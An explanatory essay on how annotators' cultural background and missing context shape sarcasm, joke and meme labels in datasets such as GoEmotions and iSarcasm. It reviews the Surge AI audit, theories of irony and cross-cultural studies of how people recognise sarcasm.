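# Annotators' cultural knowledge and the labelling of sarcasm, jokes and memes

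## How does a joke become a training label?

Sarcasm detection, humour recognition and meme classification are machine-learning tasks in which a program sorts texts or images by what their makers meant. Such programs are used in chatbots, in software that analyses customer feedback, and in content moderation, where a sneer and a compliment can use the same words. Most of them use supervised learning. Developers collect examples, people label each one ("sarcastic", "joy", "hateful"), and a training procedure adjusts a model until its outputs match the labels, including any that are wrong.

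Annotators attach the labels. Many are crowd workers, who do small paid tasks through an online platform or an outsourcing company, often far from where the material originated. That distance matters more for jokes than for, say, pictures of traffic lights. The intended meaning of sarcasm differs from its literal meaning, and a meme (an image or phrase that people reuse with variations) means little to someone who hasn't seen its earlier uses. An annotator who shares an item's cultural background is an insider to it. Outsiders, who lack that background, can understand every word of a joke without noticing that it is one.

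*GoEmotions* (Demszky, Movshovitz-Attias and colleagues, 2020) lets us see how a joke becomes a training label, because its dataset includes every annotator's vote. The dataset contains 58,009 comments from Reddit, a discussion site divided into topical forums called subreddits. Annotators tagged each comment with one or more of 27 emotions, or as neutral. The researchers came from Google, Stanford and Amazon, and Google hoped the data would help build empathetic chatbots and detectors of harmful behaviour. There is no label for sarcasm, so annotators tag a sarcastic comment with whatever they think the writer felt, such as annoyance or amusement. This tends to make missed jokes visible in the labels, as when a sarcastic comment about cold food is tagged as love.

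### From comment to gold label

Demszky and colleagues started with Reddit comments posted between 2005 and January 2019. They excluded subreddits that were not safe for work, removed comments with offensive or adult words but kept those that were merely vulgar, and limited length to between 3 and 30 tokens (words and punctuation marks). They then used a small pilot model to predict each comment's emotion and removed some of the comments expressing the most common emotions. They sampled at random from the remaining 315,000 comments, which came from 482 subreddits. The 30-token limit favours one-line replies, which often make sense only alongside the post they answer.

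One comment reads, "Can I speak to the Suns' manager?" The Suns are a basketball team from Phoenix, and asking for the manager is a stock line of indignant customers. Most likely a fan is complaining about the team by imitating one.

The annotators saw only the text of each comment, without its author or subreddit. Their instructions defined each emotion, gave a few examples, and asked them to mark the emotions the writer expressed. They could choose several, but only those they felt reasonably confident about. If they weren't certain that a comment expressed an emotion, they had to choose neutral. They could also tick a box to flag a comment as very hard to label and leave it blank, but they did this for only 1.6% of the examples. Neutral therefore covers both comments that seemed to express no emotion and comments the annotators couldn't interpret, so a puzzling joke can easily end up there.

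Three annotators rated each comment in GoEmotions, and two more rated it if no two of the first three agreed on any emotion. In all, 82 people took part. Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for GoEmotions* lists 211,225 individual ratings, about 3.6 per comment.

A copy of the raw votes on Hugging Face, a site where developers share datasets and models, has five ratings for the Suns comment. Three annotators chose curiosity, one chose curiosity and desire, and one chose confusion. Nobody chose amusement or annoyance. (By the published rule three ratings should have been enough, since any three of those five include at least two votes for curiosity. The raw data is not always as tidy as its description.)

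Demszky and colleagues then dropped every label that only one annotator had chosen, and kept the comments that still had at least one label. This removed desire and confusion from the Suns comment and left curiosity as its gold label, the label used as the correct answer in training and scoring.

In most datasets the gold label is a majority vote. GoEmotions requires only two votes for a label, which is a majority of three annotators but not of five. In *When is the 'ground truth' not quite the whole truth?*, Kucharski cites the comment "Good because I've been waiting since September!" Five annotators gave five different answers: excitement and joy; approval and relief; admiration; gratitude; and approval and desire. Only approval had two votes, so it is the gold label, although three of the five annotators had not chosen it.

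The filter left 54,263 comments, which the team split at random into 43,410 for training, 5,426 for tuning and 5,427 for the final test. According to the description in Hugging Face's *GoEmotions*, each line of the training files holds a text, the number that stands for each winning emotion, and an identifier. The individual votes are in a separate raw release, which few people need to train a model.

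Demszky and colleagues trained BERT, a language model of the time, on these pairs of text and label, and it reached an average F1 score of 0.46. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of the model's positive answers that are right with the share of the right answers it finds. By Kucharski's estimate, that score beats 87% of the human annotators at predicting the consensus. This is less impressive than it sounds, because the model has learned what the voting rule tends to produce, and the data doesn't record what the writer felt. The test comments went through the same vote as the training comments, so if the Suns comment was among them, a model that answered "amusement" would lose marks.

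### What agreement measures

Nobody has an answer key for the emotions of strangers on Reddit, so the builders of such datasets usually judge their labels by inter-annotator agreement, or how often annotators give the same label. The raw percentage can mislead. Two people who both say "not sarcastic" nearly all the time will agree nearly all the time, whether or not they read anything. Cohen's kappa, which dates from 1960, takes out the agreement that chance would produce:

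κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of items on which the two annotators agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree if each assigned labels at random but used each label as often as they actually do. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement at the level expected by chance.

Suppose annotators A and B each label the same 100 comments.

| | B: sarcastic | B: not sarcastic | Total |
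|---|---|---|---|
| A: sarcastic | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| A: not sarcastic | 0 | 60 | 60 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

The two annotators agree on 80 of the 100 comments, 20 labelled "sarcastic" and 60 "not sarcastic", so p_o is 0.80. By chance, both would say "sarcastic" on 0.40 × 0.20 of the comments and "not sarcastic" on 0.60 × 0.80, so p_e is 0.08 + 0.48 = 0.56. Kappa is then (0.80 − 0.56) / (1 − 0.56) = 0.24 / 0.44, or about 0.55. Krippendorff's alpha also corrects for chance agreement, but it works with any number of annotators and with missing ratings. It can also count two ratings that are close together as a smaller disagreement than two that are far apart.

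Neither formula accounts for whether the labels are correct. If an insider labels all 100 comments correctly and an outsider misses the 20 sarcastic ones that depend on a local reference, their kappa is 0.55. If a second outsider who makes the same mistakes then replaces the insider, the two annotators agree on every comment and kappa rises to 1. A project manager who looks only at kappa will think the labels have improved, even though both annotators now miss half of the sarcastic comments.

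Niu, El-Tawil and colleagues (2024) warn in *Rethinking Emotion Annotations in the Era of Large Language Models* that high agreement can come from a lack of diversity among the annotators. The raw GoEmotions votes on Hugging Face contain what look like examples. One comment reads "Glad to see he's already on board with Green Bays injury first mindset", a sour joke about an American football team and its injuries. Both recorded annotators marked it as joy. Another writer quotes the question "What do Scottish people look like?" and would "love to have been there to take a swing at that softball", a softball being a question that is easy to answer with a joke. All three annotators chose curiosity, and two of them added love. Both comments improve the agreement statistics, so those statistics will not reveal errors that the annotators share.

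How high was agreement in GoEmotions anyway? Alon and Ko (2021), in *GoEmotions*, the post on Google's research blog that presented the dataset, call it high, and point out that at least two annotators agreed on at least one emotion for 94% of the comments. That is a generous yardstick. It makes no correction for chance, and three or more annotators agreed on only 31%. The kappa values that Demszky and colleagues print in an appendix are more sober: 0.75 for gratitude, 0.47 for amusement, 0.19 for annoyance and 0.10 for grief, with 23 of the 27 emotions below 0.4. (They prefer a correlation measure, on which the ranking is much the same.)

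Annotators agreed most when the writer had used a tell-tale word. "Thanks" goes with gratitude, and "lol", "haha" and "funny" are the words most strongly tied to amusement. The trained model did well on the same emotions, with an F1 of 0.86 for gratitude and 0.80 for amusement. The good figures for amusement call for caution, because they presumably depend heavily on jokes marked by such words, and deadpan jokes may never have received the label.

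### Two choices that drew criticism

The team's first choice was to show annotators each comment alone. The raw files list each comment's subreddit and the identifier of the post it replied to, according to the description on Hugging Face, but the annotators' screens left out this context.

The second was to hire only native English speakers from India. Reddit's users are mostly elsewhere and many of its jokes are American, so the annotators were outsiders to much of the material. Demszky and colleagues defend the decision in a footnote, citing a 2019 study by one of the team, Alan Cowen, and others as finding that emotion judgements by Indian and US English speakers "largely occupy the same dimensions." This is thin support, because that study dealt with emotion in the sound of speech, which a listener can judge without knowing about American topics such as basketball. Two groups can also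 use the same emotional categories but put a particular comment in different ones.

At the end of their paper, Demszky and colleagues acknowledge the annotators' common origin as a possible source of bias in the dataset and say they expect it to affect the labels. They leave the question of whether the ratings hold up across cultures to future work.

### The Surge AI audit

In July 2022 the labelling company Surge AI published an audit of the GoEmotions dataset. Its staff had begun to suspect the labels after a model they trained on the dataset performed poorly. They asked Surge's own annotators whether the original emotion labels on 1,000 random comments were reasonably accurate. The annotators found strong errors in 308, which implies that about 31% of labels in the whole dataset are bad, with a 95% interval of roughly 28 to 34%.

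"Yay, cold McDonald's. My favorite." is labelled love, and "daaaaaamn girl!" is labelled anger. "Hi dying, I'm dad!" is labelled neutral, although it is a dad joke in which the father takes "I'm dying" as an introduction. "But muh narrative! Orange man caused this!!!!!" is also labelled neutral, although the writer is mocking people who blame everything on Donald Trump. Surge blamed these labels largely on the two design choices, and argued for annotators who know American English, American politics and Reddit's humour.

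The audit drew strong reactions. The Next Web's *Scathing study exposes Google's harmful approach to AI development* (2022) accepted the audit's findings and argued that Google had given its annotators an impossible task.

Surge had a commercial interest in the 31% figure. It sells data labelling, and its write-up closes with an advertisement for its platform. In *5 Q's for Edwin Chen, CEO of Surge AI* (Diebold, 2022), Chen said that even companies like Google and Meta lack the infrastructure for good datasets, which is what Surge offers. This doesn't make the count false, and several of the published labels are indefensible on any reading. But the interval of 28 to 34% covers only sampling error, not how strict the judges were, and the judges worked for Surge. Surge does not report how many people looked at each comment or how often they agreed. It also did not put its own labels through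 the same test, so we can't tell what share of a good dataset these judges would have rejected.

The cause of the errors is a still weaker point. Surge gives no count by type, and its own examples pull in different directions:

- "Orange man" does need a piece of American political knowledge, and here the diagnosis of missing culture is convincing.
- "His traps hide the fucking sun" puzzles most people until they learn that it comes from a bodybuilding forum, where traps are the trapezius muscles. An American annotator who saw the bare comment could have failed as well. What went missing was the context.
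- "These 2 are repulsive little kids" has the label approval. Surge itself can think of no explanation except low-quality work, and a lapse of attention seems the likeliest one.

The cold McDonald's example doesn't fit neatly into any of the three. Indians know McDonald's, and cold chips are disappointing everywhere. The annotators may have been unused to this style of sarcasm, or they may have seen the word "favorite" and read no further into it. Surge also blames "non-fluent labelers" for tagging "Jesus wept", an exclamation of dismay, as sadness, but the paper describes the annotators as native speakers. A fluent speaker of Indian English can have grown up with different idioms.

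There was evidence of carelessness before the audit. In September 2021 the blogger koaning, in *Bad Labels*, trained a deliberately simple model on GoEmotions and looked at the comments where its most confident predictions contradicted the labels. One comment beginning "I LOVE IT" lacked the label love, and "You're amazing thank you so much!!" lacked gratitude. These omissions might be due to inattention or to the two-vote rule, which deletes a correct label if only one annotator ticked it. A cultural gap does not explain them. We don't know how much of the 31% is of this kind.

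### Later checks

Independent researchers have since re-examined the GoEmotions labels, though usually to answer other questions. The most useful of these studies for judging Surge's figure is by Niu and colleagues, who compared the human labels with those of GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI. They recruited native speakers of American English in the United States and showed them 438 GoEmotions comments, each with both sets of labels, without saying which was which. The evaluators rated how accurately each set described the writer's emotion on a scale from 1 to 7. For the human labels, 25% of the ratings were 3 or lower, compared with 14% for GPT-4's. The evaluators preferred GPT-4's labels in 66% of their choices.

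That 25% is close to Surge's 31%, and it comes from people who don't sell a labelling service. It isn't a clean replication, though, because it counts ratings rather than comments, and the sample favoured rare emotions, which are probably harder to label. The sample also excluded comments on which the two sources gave identical labels, but this matters little. Only 48 of 486 comments were removed, and if every rating of those had been favourable, the share would still be about 23%. The effect of favouring rare emotions is harder to guess. The evaluators also often disagreed. Across the study's three datasets, when they felt confident about a comment's emotion, all three evaluators preferred the same source only 40.5% of the time, compared with the 25% expected by chance. Some of the "inaccurate" labels are surely differences of taste.

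In *Context Unlocks Emotions*, Yang, Kommineni and colleagues (2023) tested whether added context makes a comment fit its emotion label better. They had GPT-4 pick out GoEmotions comments that did not convey their labelled emotion well and add a sentence or two to bring the emotion out. Crowd workers, who each saw only one version of a comment, rated how well the label fitted on a scale from 1 to 5. Average fit rose for all nine labels tested, for example from 2.93 to 3.71 for admiration. The rise for amusement, from 3.10 to 3.46, just missed statistical significance.

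This supports the complaint that many comments are too short to label. It is poor evidence that the labels were right, because GPT-4 had the label and wrote a context to fit it, and almost any label can be made to seem right that way. For example, the comment "Maaaan, that woman is crazy! And the straightjacket type!" has the gold label admiration, and GPT-4 added lines about respect for her unwavering dedication.

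More recent work looks for individual bad labels. *Humans Hallucinate Too* (2025) prompts a language model with a comment and its existing label, and treats the label as suspect if the model fails to reproduce it. *Fear Is Not Always Fear* (2026) used a model to help revise labels in the GoEmotions training data. The revision changed the labels of 31 comments, and a classifier trained on the revised data performed slightly better. The study selected comments for review because they looked suspicious, so neither the number of changes nor the small improvement gives an error rate for the whole dataset.

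To separate these explanations, someone would have to give the same random sample of comments to Indian and American annotators, each with and without the original thread, and pay and check all four groups in the same way. If adding the thread alone corrected most of the wrong labels, Surge's first complaint would explain most of the errors. If the American annotators did much better even when both nationalities saw the thread, the second complaint would. Errors that persisted in all four groups would point to carelessness or to comments that nobody can settle. Surge changed the annotators, the screening and the quality control together, and Niu and colleagues again showed their evaluators the text without the thread.

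The gold labels are still in use. *Compression of Emotion in Language Model Representations* (November 2026), a study of how language models represent emotion, uses 36,308 GoEmotions training comments that have exactly one aggregated label. *SHALA-LLM* (June 2026) uses the raw votes instead, merges the 27 emotions into six broader ones, and trains on the distribution of votes. Such a distribution can keep a minority reading that a gold label would discard, but only if an annotator voted for it, and none chose amusement for the Suns comment.

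## What does a reader have to know to get the joke?

The annotators who chose curiosity for "Can I speak to the Suns' manager?" probably understood every word. To choose amusement or annoyance, they would also have had to recognise that the commenter was imitating a cross customer and consider why. Linguists have described this kind of inference in detail, mostly in conversation. We can use their accounts to work out what annotators need to know to understand a comment, and which label they are likely to choose if they don't know it.

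### Irony

The GoEmotions annotators tagged "Yay, cold McDonald's. My favorite." as love. The philosopher Paul Grice held that listeners expect speakers to say what they believe to be true. If a speaker openly breaks this rule, the listener looks for another meaning, which in irony is the opposite of the literal one. To get the irony in the McDonald's comment, the reader has to know that fast food is worse cold, assume that the writer thinks so too, and conclude that the comment is a complaint.

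Oprea and Magdy (2020) point out in *The Effect of Sociocultural Variables on Sarcasm Communication Online* that Grice's account covers some irony but not all. Someone who says "This was not the best movie ever" about a terrible film is being ironic but has said something true. Metaphors are literally false, but most aren't ironic.

Dan Sperber and Deirdre Wilson's deeper objection was that "What a great movie" would be useless as a way of telling us the film was bad, because we can only recognise the sarcasm if we already know what the speaker thought of the film. In their view the speaker echoes a thought that somebody had or might have had, such as the hope of seeing a good film, and expresses scorn for it. The McDonald's comment would echo the delight of someone whose hot lunch has just arrived. Roger Kreuz and Sam Glucksberg later added that the echo must remind the listener of a failed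 expectation or a broken norm, since people also repeat each other's words without irony.

Herbert Clark and Richard Gerrig proposed that an ironic speaker pretends to be a foolish person talking to an imaginary audience that takes every word at face value, and intends the real listener to see through the pretence. This theory fits the Suns comment very well, but it doesn't easily separate sarcasm from parody, which is also a pretence.

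The choice between these theories matters less for labelling than for linguistics. Banasik-Jemielniak and Kałowski (2022), in *Socio-cultural and individual factors in verbal irony use and understanding*, follow a proposal that all three describe an open clash between what speakers seem to say and what they mean. To notice the clash, a reader has to know the situation, the relevant norm and roughly what the speaker thinks. In Oprea and Magdy's example of a norm, Alice looks into the oven, finds the overbaked cake that Bob forgot about, and says "Brilliant job!" Her sarcasm works only if Bob also believes that people shouldn't serve overbaked cakes. Wallace, Choe and colleagues (2014), in *Humans Require Context to Infer Ironic Intent (so Computers Probably do, too)*, illustrate the speaker's attitude with a glowing review of the vampire romance *Twilight*, which is probably ironic if the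 reviewer usually reads Dostoevsky.

Speakers normally try to make sure their listeners have this knowledge. Banasik-Jemielniak and Kałowski cite Kreuz's "principle of inferability", by which people use irony when they are fairly certain that the audience will get it. A Reddit commenter judges this for the readers of one subreddit, not for a crowd worker in another country who sees the comment years later, without the thread.

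### Jokes and memes

A joke need not mean the opposite of what it says. In 1985 the linguist Victor Raskin, who later extended his theory with Salvatore Attardo, described a joke as a text that fits, at least in part, two opposed scripts. A script is what people know about a typical situation, such as who takes part in a visit to the barber and what they do. Loakman, Maladry and Lin (2023), in *The Iron(ic) Melting Pot*, analyse the pun "the greyhound stopped to get a hare cut". The word "greyhound" brings to mind a dog chasing hares. "Cut" doesn't fit the chase, so the reader reinterprets "hare" as "hair" and thinks of a visit to the barber instead.

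To get the joke in "Hi dying, I'm dad!", the reader has to know the routine and fill in the missing first half, "I'm dying". People who have never met the routine see only a garbled greeting and could reasonably label it neutral, which is its label in GoEmotions.

Incongruity alone isn't funny. Loakman and colleagues mention Noam Chomsky's famous sentence "Colourless green ideas sleep furiously", which is grammatical nonsense with no second script to rescue it. Outsiders who lack one of a joke's scripts are in much the same position. In another of their examples, Donald Trump changes a lightbulb because he has heard that Barack Obama installed it. Readers who don't know that Trump reversed many of Obama's decisions are left with an odd reason for changing a lightbulb. (Republicans may follow the joke perfectly well and still not laugh, which is a different problem.)

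Memes also require knowledge of earlier memes. In "Gonna Tell My Kids", people post a picture and say they will tell their children it shows a famous person or event, which it plainly doesn't. In *MemeBridge*, Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) discuss a version that playfully rewrites history to exaggerate the relationship between the pop singers Shawn Mendes and Camila Cabello. They suggest that someone in China who knows neither the format nor the singers may be confused. Such a person would probably label the meme neutral rather than humorous. Seeing a few more examples would quickly teach them the format, but not who the singers are.

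Zhu and colleagues had the language model GPT-4o sort their 621 American memes, and it classed 529 of them (85%) as requiring cultural rather than general knowledge. One of the researchers labelled 200 of the memes by hand and agreed with the model on 95.5% of them. The 85% figure can't be applied to memes in general, because the team had asked 100 Americans for memes together with ways in which foreigners might misunderstand them, and then dropped those that other Americans rated low on cultural significance.

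### What outsiders may not know

The most obvious gap is in knowledge of people and events. In *Multi3Hate*, Bui, von der Wense and Lauscher (2024) showed the same memes to annotators in the United States, Germany, Mexico, India and China, with the captions in each country's language. One caption reads "just in time for new year in cologne". Most annotators in Germany labelled this meme as hate speech, and most in each of the other four countries did not. People filed about 1,200 criminal complaints over events in Cologne on New Year's Eve 2015, nearly half of them for sexual offences, and a bitter argument about Germany's refugee policy followed. Anyone who doesn't know about that night sees a caption about arriving on time for a party, and "non-hate speech" is the obvious label. We can't tell from the votes, though, how many of the other annotators knew about Cologne and found the meme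 acceptable anyway.

Everyday norms are harder to notice, because insiders rarely state them. The cold McDonald's comment depends on a norm that nearly everyone knows, but a remark that Loakman and colleagues discuss depends on one that many people don't. The writer "never knew something could be 80% halal". Food is normally either halal, meaning permitted under Islamic law, or not, so the percentage is absurd. To a reader who doesn't know this, the writer seems pleased to have learned a fact. Many Americans would miss the joke and an annotator in India might well get it, so whether someone is an insider depends on the item.

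A reader may know a slang or dialect word but take it in the wrong sense. Zhu and colleagues gave their American contributors the example of "Netflix and chill", an invitation to sex that a foreigner could take as an invitation to watch a film. According to Surge AI, the bodybuilding comment "His traps hide the fucking sun" has the labels neutral and anger in GoEmotions. An annotator who didn't understand "traps" would choose neutral, and the swear word probably explains the anger label.

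Conventions of form include the "Gonna Tell My Kids" template, the dad joke and fixed phrases. Zeng and Li (2022), in *A Survey in Automatic Irony Processing*, mention a Chinese saying that honourable people often forget things. Chinese readers need little context to take it as a dig at someone forgetful. In translation it sounds like a compliment, and an outsider could reasonably label it as admiration.

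Finally, a reader has to know the tone of a community. To label "Hi dying, I'm dad!" as amusement, the reader should understand the pun and also know that people enjoy dad jokes for being bad. Other comments on Surge's list depend almost entirely on tone. "\*aggressively tells friend I love them\*" has the label anger, and "hell yeah my brother" has annoyance. On much of Reddit, swearing and mock aggression are ways of being friendly, but an annotator from a more formal setting may read them as hostile.

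These gaps often occur together. To understand a comment that someone "is bae, how dare you", the reader has to know that "bae" is a term of affection and that the anger is feigned. The annotators labelled it as anger. Surge thinks they missed both points, but this is a guess, like all its explanations for single errors, since nobody asked the annotators what they had understood.

### Context that anyone would need

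Even readers who share the writer's culture need context, such as the post an item answers, the forum it appears in or the writer's earlier comments. Someone raised in America would still have to know the forum to interpret an example from Surge: "We SERIOUSLY NEED to have Jail Time based on a person's race". It is a racist demand in a forum about law, but in a forum where people invent fantasy worlds, the races are presumably elves and dwarves.

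Wallace and colleagues measured how often annotators ask for context beyond the text. Three university students labelled 10,401 sentences from 3,020 Reddit comments as ironic or not. The comments came from six subreddits about politics, religion and technology. If the text alone wasn't enough, the students could ask to see the discussion or the web page it was about, but they had to give an answer first. On average they asked for context on 30% of the comments, though one student did so for 12% and another for 56%.

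The odds that at least one student had requested context were about 4.5 times as high for comments that at least one student finally labelled ironic as for the rest. A student who suspected irony had more reason to check, so this doesn't prove that the irony was invisible without context. Among the comments for which the first student requested context, 86 went from ironic to unironic and 30 went the other way. The other two students showed the same tendency. Annotators who see only the text can therefore mistake unironic comments for ironic ones, as well as miss irony.

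One comment in the study praised the Republican senator Ted Cruz for a "talkathon" that had "really made the republicans look like the sane ones". All three students asked for context. The comment came from a subreddit for conservatives, which suggested that the writer was sincere. But the same person had repeatedly derided Cruz elsewhere. After seeing this, all three students labelled the comment ironic. A reader needs both a knowledge of American politics to understand what the comment is about and the writer's history to decide whether it is sincere.

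Wallace and colleagues also trained a simple classifier of the time that used words and punctuation. The features that best predicted irony were the exclamation mark and the words "yeah", "guys", "oh" and "shocked". The classifier made more mistakes on the comments for which the students had wanted context.

Context and culture are sometimes hard to separate. The comment about traps came from a subreddit called nattyorjuice, a name that would help only readers who know that "natty" means built without steroids and "juice" means steroids. The photograph it replied to, of a man with enormous shoulders, would have helped anyone. Oprea and Magdy found that extra context reduced non-native speakers' disadvantage in recognising sarcasm, so the right context can close part of what looks like a cultural gap.

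### Is sarcasm itself different elsewhere?

People in some countries may also be less used to sarcasm and slower to suspect it. Psychologists have studied this, but mostly by asking people how often they are sarcastic rather than testing how well they recognise sarcasm.

The use of sarcasm differs even within one country. Dress, Kreuz and colleagues (2008), in *Regional Variation in the Use of Sarcasm*, asked students in New York and Tennessee to complete imaginary conversations and define sarcasm. The New Yorkers wrote more sarcastic replies and reported using sarcasm more. More of them also found it funny, 56% compared with 35% of the Tennessee students, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *The Science of Sarcasm*.

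Researchers usually compare countries with the Sarcasm Self-Report Scale, a questionnaire about people's own habits. Banasik-Jemielniak and Kałowski describe a 2021 survey by Dawn Blasko and others of 836 people in China, the United States and Mexico. The Chinese participants scored lowest, but all three groups gave very similar reasons for being sarcastic. Sheik Dawood, Kazmerski and Blasko (2023), in *Understanding Sarcasm across Cultures*, added Sweden and Singapore and again found differences in use. Sheik Dawood, Edwards and colleagues (2026) presented the latest results, from 1,231 adults in five countries, at a conference in May. Age and sex predicted how much sarcasm people used, and cultural values added some nuance. Zajączkowska, Branowska and colleagues (2025), in *Sarcasm Use in Polish and Turkish*, also studied age, gender and personality alongside nationality, in 332 speakers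 of the two languages.

National stereotypes about irony are not particularly well supported. In *Americans don't do Irony* (2019), Simpson reports how over 300 people around the world reacted to six short stories. North Americans called the events ironic about as often as the British did, although the proportions varied from story to story. Banasik-Jemielniak and Kałowski warn against predicting a person's behaviour from their country's average score on a trait such as collectivism, because patterns that hold between countries can weaken or reverse between individuals.

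In *Cross-cultural nuances in sarcasm comprehension*, Du, He and Chu (2024) directly tested how well 48 Americans and 48 Chinese students proficient in English recognised sarcasm. In one of the 48 short scenarios, Aimee thinks that Abi's drawing isn't very good and texts her "Great drawing." Participants rated how likely Abi was to realise that Aimee disliked it. The Chinese students understood the sarcasm less well. Yet participants with more collectivist values tended to understand it better, and the Chinese group was the more collectivist of the two. A simple explanation based on national culture doesn't account for both results. The Chinese students were also working in a second language, which may explain much of the gap.

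A larger study supports that suspicion. Zhu and Filik, in *Individual Differences in Sarcasm Interpretation and Use* (2023), gave 221 people in the UK and 221 in China the same 48 scenarios, each in their own language. In one, someone helping with a Lego structure accidentally knocks part of it down, and the builder says either "You are a good helper" or "You are a bad helper." On a scale from 1 to 7, the British participants rated the sarcastic remarks 6.15 for sarcasm and the Chinese participants rated them 6.02, which was not a statistically significant difference. Yet the British participants reported using much more sarcasm themselves, averaging 65.9 on the self-report scale against 49.5 for the Chinese participants. So when the situation was spelled out in their own language, the group that used less sarcasm recognised it about as well as the other group.

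The two groups did differ on blunt criticism, which the Chinese participants rated as more sarcastic than the British did (3.07 against 2.01). The Chinese word for sarcasm may cover more kinds of mockery than the English one. If so, translated labelling instructions could produce different labels even when annotators understand the remark. The Chinese participants also rated the sarcastic remarks as more aggressive than the British did (4.98 against 3.99). If asked to mark hostile comments, the two groups might well have given different labels to remarks that both had understood.

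## Whose reading counts as the right label?

The British and Chinese participants who disagreed about how aggressive a sarcastic remark was had mostly understood it, so it would be odd to call either group wrong. It is easier to say that an annotator who tags "Yay, cold McDonald's. My favorite." as love is wrong, because that annotator seems to have missed the sarcasm. But a label can record what the author meant, what the intended audience understands, or what each reader perceives, and it can be wrong by one of these standards and right by another.

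The choice depends on what the labels are for. A chatbot answering a disgruntled customer needs labels that reflect what the author meant. A forum's moderators may care more about how its regular readers understand a post, because an insult that everyone there takes as affection doesn't start a fight. A charity that wants to know how people in five countries will react to a poster needs each reader's perception, including misreadings. Oprea and Magdy (2019) make a similar division in *iSarcasm*, recommending the author's intention for tasks such as opinion mining and the readings of different audiences for detecting hate speech.

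### One tweet, three answers

In *Sarcasm Detection is Way Too Easy!*, Abu Farha, Wilson and colleagues (2022) use the tweet "Another gorgeous day in sunny Accrington!" as an example of sarcasm that requires knowledge of the world, in this case of the weather in a town in the north of England. The tweet's author also supplied a plain version: "It's another wet and windy day in typically wet and windy Accrington."

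An annotator in Manila who has never heard of Accrington will probably label the tweet "not sarcastic". This is wrong about what the author meant, which we know because the author has told us. If the author was writing for people who live nearby, it is almost certainly wrong about how the intended audience would understand the tweet too. But the label is a valid record of how the tweet strikes someone in Manila, which a tourist board might want to know. It becomes an error when a developer uses it to train a model to identify what the author meant.

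GoEmotions mixes the standards: it asked annotators about the author's emotions, but its gold labels record the perceptions they shared.

### How well do annotators recover the author's meaning?

A label can come from the person who wrote the text (an author label) or from anyone else (a third-party label). To build the iSarcasm dataset, Oprea and Magdy asked Twitter users for links to one sarcastic and three non-sarcastic tweets from their own past. Each user also explained why the sarcastic tweet was sarcastic and reworded it to say the same thing without sarcasm. The tweets had to be at least 48 hours old, so that nobody could write one for the survey, and the researchers threw out responses that took under three minutes. A linguist then rejected sarcastic tweets whose explanations were unclear or unjustified. Of the 1,236 sarcastic tweets, 777 remained, along with 3,707 of the 3,708 non-sarcastic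 ones.

Checks on whole responses would have removed both kinds of tweet, so the linguist presumably removed nearly all of the missing sarcastic ones. Even in a dataset of author labels, then, a third party could reject tweets and seems to have rejected about 37% of the sarcastic ones.

Three crowd workers judged whether each test tweet was sarcastic, and the majority decided the label. The workers missed 26 of the 87 tweets that their authors had meant sarcastically (30%). Of the 111 tweets they labelled sarcastic, 50 were not meant that way (45%). The 45% depends heavily on the mix of tweets. The workers mislabelled only 13% of the non-sarcastic tweets, but there were over four times as many of those as sarcastic ones. With equal numbers of both kinds, the same error rates would make about 16% of the "sarcastic" labels wrong.

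Oprea and Magdy conclude that third-party annotation for sarcasm "should not be trusted", but their figures don't measure a cultural gap. They chose annotators from the same country and of the same gender so that differences in background wouldn't add noise, and nearly all the people who wrote the texts were British or American. The annotators still agreed only modestly with each other, with kappas between 0.36 and 0.39.

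Researchers had earlier used hashtags such as #sarcasm as easily collected author labels. Oprea and Magdy re-examined one such dataset. Its builders had removed the hashtags before showing the tweets to annotators, who labelled 58% of the tagged tweets as not sarcastic. The comparison is a little unfair to the annotators, since people may add the hashtag because the words alone won't convey the sarcasm. None of the tweets in iSarcasm had such a hashtag.

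Abu Farha and colleagues ran a larger comparison in 2022, using 1,400 author-labelled texts each in English and Arabic. Five native speakers judged each text, after passing a short test on clear-cut cases. In a second task, people saw 200 sarcastic texts in each language, each beside its author's plain rewording, and picked the sarcastic version. The researchers compared the human answers with those of the best systems in a competition held that year.

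| | English, F1 for sarcasm | Arabic, F1 for sarcasm | English pairs, accuracy | Arabic pairs, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individual people | 0.523 | 0.525 | 0.819 | 0.909 |
| Majority of five people | 0.613 | 0.665 | 0.970 | 0.935 |
| Best model of 2022 | 0.605 | 0.563 | 0.870 | 0.930 |

Individuals did somewhat worse than the best model on all four tests. The majority vote did best on every test, though only narrowly on two. Voting helped because different people missed different texts. The models are long out of date, but the human scores are still informative, and they were not high. The English majority missed 39 of the 200 sarcastic texts and wrongly labelled 164 of the other 1,200 as sarcastic, so about half of its "sarcastic" labels contradicted the author.

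The researchers attribute 27 of those 39 misses (69%) to a lack of information about the speaker or the world. In Arabic, they attribute 52% of the misses to a lack of world knowledge, and many of the rest involved idioms or proverbs. The annotators also missed 8 of the 21 sarcastic texts that contained dialect words, although all were native Arabic speakers.

The gap also appears outside sarcasm. For *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) collected 729 social media posts from 123 people in the United States, who marked the emotions in their own posts using the GoEmotions list. Six other people then labelled each post. Three matched the author in age group, gender and race, and three differed in at least two of these. The matched annotators had an average F1 of 0.32 against the authors' labels, and the others 0.28. Five language models of the time reached 0.40.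 Similarity helped, but the difference between the two groups is small compared with the gap between either group and the author. Age, gender and race are also poor indicators of whether a reader knows what a post refers to. One author wrote "Introducing Toki!:) He's a ringneck dove." and marked it as love, excitement and optimism, which would be hard to infer from the text alone.

### When the author is the odd one out

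Author labels can also be unreliable. Abu Farha and colleagues suspect that some of theirs are mistakes, such as the "non-sarcastic" label on a complaint about losing a follower that ends "Dontcha love Twitter". Li and colleagues found that some writers had marked their own posts as neutral even though the posts were full of emotional language, and point out that outsiders cannot check such labels.

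Jang and Frassinelli (2025), in *The Difficult Case of Intended and Perceived Sarcasm*, studied 7,036 replies to short imagined situations. The speakers rated their own sarcasm from 1 to 6, and four to six observers rated it too. In one situation, Steve, who once spent half a year in Japan, brings up Japanese customs at every meal, and the speaker replies, "That's cool to hear!" The observers rated the reply 6 for sarcasm, but the speaker rated it 1. In another, Steve asks about the plan for a date and the speaker replies, "We're going for Malaysian and then a gig." The speaker rated this reply 6, but the observers rated it 1.

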